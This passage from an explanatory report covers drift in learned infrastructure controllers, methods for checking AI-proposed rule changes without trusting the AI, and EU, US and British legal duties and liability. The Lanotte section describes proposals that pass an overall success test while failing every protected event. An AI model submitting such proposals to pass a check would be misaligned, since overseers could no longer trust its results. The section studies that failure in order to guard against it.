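4. Engineers update the monitor, guard, fallback and tests together, so that none of them still uses the old limit.

Software could also propose the new wording. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) describes a way to check an AI's proposals without having to trust the AI. Each rule requires a certain response within a set time after a certain event, in at least (say) 90% of cases. Designers permanently fix the events the rule must always cover, the responses it must always require, and the permitted ranges for the deadline and the success rate. An automatic check rejects any proposal outside these bounds.

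It then tests the chosen proposal on new events, so the proposal can't pass merely by fitting past data. Events already under way keep their original rule. If a new deadline takes effect at noon, a pedestrian who pressed the button at 11:59 still has the old deadline.

Protecting the wording isn't enough, because a high overall success rate can hide failures on the protected events. If 1% of events are protected and the rule fails on all of them, it can still succeed 99% of the time. Lanotte therefore requires the protected events to pass a separate test.

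In the main experiment, every protected event failed and every other event succeeded. A test of the overall success rate accepted the proposal in all 200 runs when protected events made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the total, and in 167 of 200 when they made up 7%. The double test never accepted it. The AI ranked proposals by predicted overall success and never received the success rate for protected events, so it had not tried to cheat.

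Another experiment used 30,000 artificial hospital alarms to test a proposal to extend the response deadline from three time units to eight. Staff met the new deadline for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones. The proposal passed the overall test but failed the double test.

The extra protection makes the double test slow. It needs at least 928 protected events to establish a 90% success rate, even if none of them fail. If protected events make up 1% of all events, the test needs about 92,800 events, or roughly six months at a junction with 500 button presses a day. In one experiment the true success rate for protected events was 92%, which meets the requirement, but the double test did not accept the proposal in any of 100 runs before time ran out.

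None of the data come from infrastructure, and Lanotte notes that a pass covers the events in the test, not later ones. A more basic problem is that a longer deadline is easier to meet, so a weaker rule within the permitted range is more likely to pass. The test can show that the system complies with a new rule, but the rule's owner still has to decide whether the rule is good.

### How small relaxations add up

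In 1997 the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how pressure from costs and workload can move a system towards unacceptable operation through a series of changes that each succeed locally. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) measures part of this process in software that retries failed requests. In the test runs, 667 requests succeeded only on the third attempt, but every retry adds work, so operators limit the share of attempts that can be retries.

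In two of the runs, 20 of 120 attempts were retries, or 16.7%, against a limit of 50%. Both had a margin of 33.3 percentage points, but the share had just fallen in one and risen in the other. Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20%, which cut the margin to 3.3 points without any change in the software's behaviour. The two kinds of change combine as

change in margin = change in limit − change in measured value

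The same formula shows how approved relaxations can hide drift. Suppose the junction's 60-second limit gets five extra seconds for roadworks, then five more for a bus lane, and so on. After each change, engineers retrain the policy to use the extra time:

| Relaxations so far | Limit | Longest wait | Margin on current limit | Margin on original limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 s | 58 s | 2 s | 2 s |
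| 1 | 65 s | 63 s | 2 s | −3 s |
| 3 | 75 s | 73 s | 2 s | −13 s |
| 5 | 85 s | 83 s | 2 s | −23 s |

Each time, the limit and the wait both rise by five seconds, so the margin on the current limit stays the same. No alarm sounds, and each approval looks minor compared with the previous one. Only the last column shows that pedestrians now wait 25 seconds longer than they did at the start.

That column is meaningful only if the operator measures the same thing throughout. In Krasnovsky's tests, components sometimes split or merged. A monitor that kept its original list of components gave the wrong compliance result in 48 of 129 assessments, while one with an updated list gave the right result in all 304 of its assessments. The faults were scripted, and the retry limits had no established link to real service failures, so it is still unknown whether such monitoring prevents accidents.

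For the junction, the operator could give temporary relaxations an end date, so that the extra time for roadworks expires when the roadworks finish. It could also cap the total relaxation at, say, five seconds above the original limit. The bus lane request would then need the same approval as a new rule, and the form would show the original limit of 60 seconds.

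## Legal duties, standards and accountability

Most of the practices described so far are voluntary. No general law makes an operator measure its pedestrian waits against the original limit or rehearse its fallback controller. Some laws do require related practices, and breaching them can lead to a penalty. A technical standard binds an operator only when a law, regulator or contract requires it. Guidance is not binding, although a court may use it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

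### The EU AI Act and its dates

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its most detailed duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk list includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a lift. They were delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. Another postponement is possible, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers chose fixed dates rather than dates that depend on the standards.

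The law presumes that a system built to an official "harmonised" standard complies with the duties that standard covers. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have published one such standard, on quality management. The rest are still in development. An operator that orders a controller in early 2027 may therefore have to write its own testing and logging requirements into the contract.

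### Is an optimising controller a safety component?

Most learned controllers save energy or reduce delay, so a supplier might argue that they have nothing to do with safety. The amended Act gives two tests, and a component that meets either one is a safety component:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

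The July amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience. The next paragraph limits that exclusion, which doesn't apply to an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier defines a controller's intended purpose, but calling it an optimiser isn't enough to exclude it, because the consequences of its failure also matter.

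The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are narrower. They treat AI in critical infrastructure as a safety component only if it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting danger or limiting harm, which leaves little room for the second test. They also take account of any backup system that could prevent the harm. A system counts as high-risk only if a national government has formally identified the organisation using it as a "critical entity". The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway.

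The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) date from May, before the amendment, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in November. Even the final version won't be binding, and the draft acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

**Traffic signals.** The draft lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but excludes analytics platforms that only offer insights. The controller at the hypothetical junction would therefore be high-risk even if its reward covered only vehicle delay. This is sensible, because a green light that comes too late can leave a queue of cars on the tram tracks. Signal cabinets usually contain separate hardware that prevents conflicting green lights. This hardware wouldn't keep cars off the tracks, because it doesn't measure queues,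 though a supplier could present it as a backup.

The draft has no example of a voltage controller, so the answer has to come from the two tests. Suppose a learned controller adjusts solar inverters to reduce power losses on a feeder. If a fault could raise the voltage to 1.15 times nominal and start a fire in a home, the controller meets the second test. If every inverter has its own reliable cut-off at 1.10 times nominal, the same fault would waste some solar power but probably endanger nobody.

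An operator can replace the policy in simulation with one that always gives the worst permitted command, and check whether the independent protection still keeps people safe. A fault that would only ruin appliances is harder to classify, because the definition mentions property but the paragraph that limits the exclusion for optimisers mentions only health and safety.

The table applies the draft to controllers from earlier sections, as if they were all in the EU:

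| Controller | Could its failure endanger people? | Could its user be a critical entity? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals at the junction | Yes, through the queue on the tracks | Yes, the road authority | High-risk |
| Voltage control without independent cut-offs | Yes | Yes, the distribution company | High-risk |
| Voltage control with independent cut-offs | Probably not | Yes, the distribution company | Not high-risk |
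| Hotel cooling | Probably not | Not as a heating supplier, since that entry covers district heating and cooling | Not high-risk |
| One household's battery | Not by itself | No | Not high-risk |

The last row leaves a gap because fifty household batteries can together overload a transformer, yet none of their controllers is likely to be high-risk. A company that controls all fifty could be a critical entity, because the draft includes businesses that combine many customers' supply or demand.

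Advisory tools are harder to classify. Under the draft, AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but AI that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not, nor is AI whose detected anomalies a person then checks. GridOptions, which offers control-room staff a choice of actions on a high-voltage grid, could plausibly be classified either way.

### What happens when a controller is retrained

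A controller that enters service before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A city therefore has until 2030 to make its older signal controllers comply, while a private grid company could run an unchanged controller from 2027 indefinitely.

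This gives the company a reason to leave the controller alone, even when the network around it changes. The exemption doesn't require the company to check for distribution shift, and it's unclear how much retraining would end the exemption. The Act's preamble compares a significant change to a "substantial modification", a change that wasn't planned for in the original compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, but a controller from 2027 may never have had such an assessment.

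For newer systems, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, which the supplier of an infrastructure controller normally carries out itself. But if a system keeps learning in service, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications. A district-cooling controller could adopt a new policy every night under a single assessment, and as with the hotel's nightly learner, many small changes could add up. The documented limits should apply to the total change since the assessed release, not to each night's change.

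An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk controller takes over the supplier's legal duties. Under the July amendment, the original supplier must then provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so a buyer should look for such a clause before signing. Suppliers of components must also agree in writing on what information and help they will provide. The amendment allows fines for breaching either duty.

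### Reliability law in the United States

NERC writes mandatory reliability standards for North America's high-voltage grid, which the federal energy regulator, FERC, enforces. A law-firm article on Mondaq (2026) raises but does not answer the question of whether an AI decision that breaks a standard carries the same legal exposure as a human one.

The reliability standards place duties on registered companies according to their role, which suggests that a company remains responsible when a learned controller acts for it. VAR-002, for example, requires the operator of a generator to follow the voltage schedule that the grid company gives it. If a learned controller departs from that schedule without a permitted reason, the generator's operator has broken the standard, just as it would have if an employee had made the mistake.

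The article on Mondaq notes that even unintentional violations can bring substantial penalties. The size of a penalty depends partly on whether the company had a compliance programme, reported the violation itself and cooperated with investigators. Monitoring for drift is therefore useful even when it fails to prevent a violation, because it helps the company notice and report the violation quickly.

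Two other standards affect learned controllers more directly. PER-003 requires grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with certified people, so a controller can assist them but can't replace them. CIP-010 requires companies to authorise and record changes to covered computer systems. The Mondaq article warns that this may be difficult with AI models that change often. New weights in the same neural network can alter every action the controller takes, so it would be safer to log them as a change, even though a company might argue that they are data and not new software.

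Pricing software creates a separate legal risk. If several generators use similar AI models to set their bids, regulators may suspect collusion or market manipulation even though nobody planned it. Similar unplanned coordination occurs when home batteries all charge in the same low-price hour.

NERC's standards mostly cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, so they don't apply to a neighbourhood feeder or a traffic signal. State utility commissions regulate many of the companies that run local grids. Mondaq reported that, as of August 2026, no commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. Arizona's commission asked electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. Its questions don't directly cover controllers that operate equipment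 in real time.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict computing, but it also requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk-management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the federal standards institute. It could include drift alarms and retraining checks, but because the duty is general, the company decides whether to include them.

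A federal executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to help protect infrastructure from AI-enabled threats. Its measures concern cybersecurity, so they offer little help with a controller that drifts without an attacker.

### A voltage limit in Britain

Britain's Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 take a simpler approach. They set a nominal supply of 230 volts for homes and allow it to go up to 10% above or 6% below that figure. In the notation used earlier, the rule is

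Always (v ≥ 216.2 and v ≤ 253)

where v is measured in volts. The rule applies whether an engineer, a transformer's automatic switch or a learned policy controls the voltage. A policy that once peaked at 248 volts and now peaks at 252 still complies, but its robustness margin has shrunk from 5 volts to 1. The law doesn't require the company to act on that warning.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is broader. It requires employers to run their business, as far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing the public to health or safety risks. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A company that had ignored a drift alarm for two weeks while a tested fallback was available would find this hard to prove.

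### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61508, the source of the safety integrity levels used in "Testing a controller before it operates equipment", predates most learned controllers. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction at level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI more fully and distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that doesn't but can still affect one. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't set requirements for certifying products.

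A learned controller with a separate protective relay belongs in the second group. In the earlier example, the two together let a dangerous overload go uninterrupted at most once per million hours. Suppose the policy drifts and causes an overload every 100 hours instead of every 1,000, while the relay still fails to trip once per 1,000 overloads:

(1 / 100) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 uninterrupted overload per 100,000 hours

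The relay is as reliable as before, but the danger is ten times as great. An operator should therefore count how often the relay has to act, even if the learned controller is not officially part of the safety function.

### Voluntary guidance

CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. It covers the everyday running of a controller, as well as the records, staff skills and thresholds for returning to control without AI discussed in the previous section.

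Operators should define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, and use them to detect drift. They can begin with fixed limits and add more sophisticated anomaly detection as they gain experience.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many of the controllers described here. Control room staff could not approve each speed limit on Interstate 24, for example. The agencies also suggest a more practical approach: using safety thresholds, separate sensors or changes of state to decide when a person must step in. Staff would approve the permitted range in advance and deal with the exceptions.

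Contracts should require suppliers to explain where AI is embedded in their products, list the software components and say where the models are hosted. Suppliers should also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should control when AI features are switched on or off, and should ask whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier. To protect against drift, the operator should also ask for notice of every retraining, including which dates and conditions the new data cover.

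CISA and ASD's ACSC write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can produce plausible but false information. The agencies see a place for language models mainly in business systems, and for predictive models closer to the equipment. The AI agents that check outage requests at the California grid operator seem compatible with this advice as long as the human reviewers actually check the results.

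The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computer systems. An industry project may help to fill the gap for electricity. T&D World reports that EPRI, an American electricity research institute, has launched SAFERai.power to help utilities judge whether an AI system is ready for operational use. It plans to produce:

- a risk framework that covers failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails
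- templates in which suppliers and utilities document the risks
- an open-source assessment toolkit

More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including NERC and several large grid operators. NERC's membership doesn't make the results binding, but utilities could write the templates into their contracts.

Another framework, AAIGF-E, has 111 controls. With that many, an operator should mark the checks it must repeat after each retraining, because checks done only before launch can't detect later drift.

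### What each source requires for drift

| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | NERC standards, in force | December 2025 guidance, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Evidence of compliance with each standard | Inputs, outputs and the AI's own commands |
| Monitoring | A plan from the supplier, and monitoring by the operator | The state of the grid, not the quality of a policy | Safe bounds and anomaly detection |
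| Human oversight | Trained people who can override or stop the system | Certified staff at real-time control desks | People involved in critical actions |
| Change control | New assessment after a substantial modification | Authorised and recorded changes to covered computers | Tests in simulation before an update goes live |
| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days, or two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Listed events, generally within 24 hours | AI failures included in incident plans |

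None of the three requires an operator to report that the guard is intervening more often, so a regulator may never find out that the policy is getting worse.

Six months of logs may also be too few. Diagnosing a fault that appears when schools reopen in September may require comparison with logs from the previous September, so the operator should keep logs for at least a year.

### One incident, three parties

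Suppose the hypothetical junction is in an EU city whose road authority is a critical entity. A supplier's learned controller has run the signals since January 2028, and the authority is the operator.

1. In August the supplier retrains the policy on summer data. The release notes don't mention that the school was closed.
2. On 4 September the operator installs the new release after three days in shadow mode. Its own procedure requires a month.
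3. On 11 September the alarm on the intervention rate goes off. The duty engineer logs it and leaves the controller running.
4. On 14 September, as school closes, the side-street queue reaches the tram tracks. A tram hits a car and seriously injures the driver.
5. Investigators discover that the national AI regulator had received a report of the same fault from another city in June and had not followed it up.

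| Party | What it controlled | Where it failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training data and release notes | Released a policy with an undisclosed gap in its data | Data records, test results |
| Operator | Installation and daily running | Cut the test short and left the controller on after an alarm | Release log, alarm log |
| Regulator | Warnings to other users | Did not act on the June report | Correspondence |

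Under the AI Act, the operator must immediately tell the supplier and the regulator about an accident. The supplier must report the accident within 15 days and investigate it. Until the supplier has informed the authorities, it must not change the controller in a way that could affect the search for causes, so retraining the controller before then to fix the fault would be a mistake.

The Act doesn't provide compensation for the driver. The EU's new product liability directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It makes the supplier liable for injuries caused by a defective update under the supplier's control, even if the supplier wasn't careless. The driver might also have a claim against the operator under national negligence law. Compensation from a regulator is usually much harder to get, and a regulator's inaction wouldn't excuse the supplier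 or the operator.

The supplier created the fault, but the operator had the last good opportunity to prevent the accident, since it had a validated fallback controller and three days' warning. A fair division of responsibility would probably give both a substantial share, though small changes to the facts would shift it. If the supplier had written "not tested during school terms" in the release notes, the operator would bear more of the responsibility. If the supplier's software had hidden the guard's interventions, the alarm might never have sounded, and the supplier would bear more. If the operator had retrained the policy itself, it might have had the supplier's legal duties as well as its own.

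On the American high-voltage grid, the registered company would pay the penalty for breaking a NERC standard, even if a supplier's update caused the violation. It would need a contract that lets it recover the money from the supplier. For physical damage, the Mondaq article lists three possible claims: product liability against the supplier, negligence against the company for poor testing or oversight, and strict liability if AI controls an abnormally dangerous activity. Standard insurance policies may exclude losses related to AI, according to the article, so an operator should check its coverage before the live trial.

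### Are new rules needed?

Existing reliability law covers many of the important effects of specification drift. Britain's voltage limit applies whether a breach is caused by a drifted control policy, a worn-out switch or a typing error. The limit doesn't depend on a definition of AI, so nobody can avoid it by relabelling a product. Rules that do depend on such definitions are harder to put into practice. Two years after the EU's AI Act came into force, lawmakers had to clarify its definition of a safety component and postpone the duties that depend on it.

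A rule about results is broken only once the bad result occurs, and such rules don't cover everything. The 60-second pedestrian wait is only a city's promise, and no single household is responsible for keeping the total load on its feeder below 200 kW. NERC penalizes registered companies, so a supplier that conceals a known failure may face no direct NERC penalty. A company can also comply with every voltage limit while keeping no record of what its control policy proposed, which makes the cause of a later accident much harder to find.

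The better course is probably to keep the existing limits and add a few duties for any automatic controller that can break them:

- Log both the action the controller proposed and the action the equipment carried out.
- Test and record every retrained release as a new release.
- Require suppliers to disclose known failure modes and gaps in the training data.
- Report a lasting rise in the intervention rate, even if no limit has been broken.

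These duties would apply whether or not a controller counts as a safety component. They are not obviously impractical, since the Interstate 24 team has already published how often each of its guards intervened in 34 million decisions.

The main objection to a reporting duty is the burden on small operators and regulators. False alarms are frequent on a large network, so a duty to report every alarm would make the useful warnings hard to find. Operators should have to report only after checking the sensors and confirming that the rise that set off the alarm has lasted. A small town with one learned signal controller could leave most of this work to its supplier, but it would still need someone on duty who can switch the controller off.
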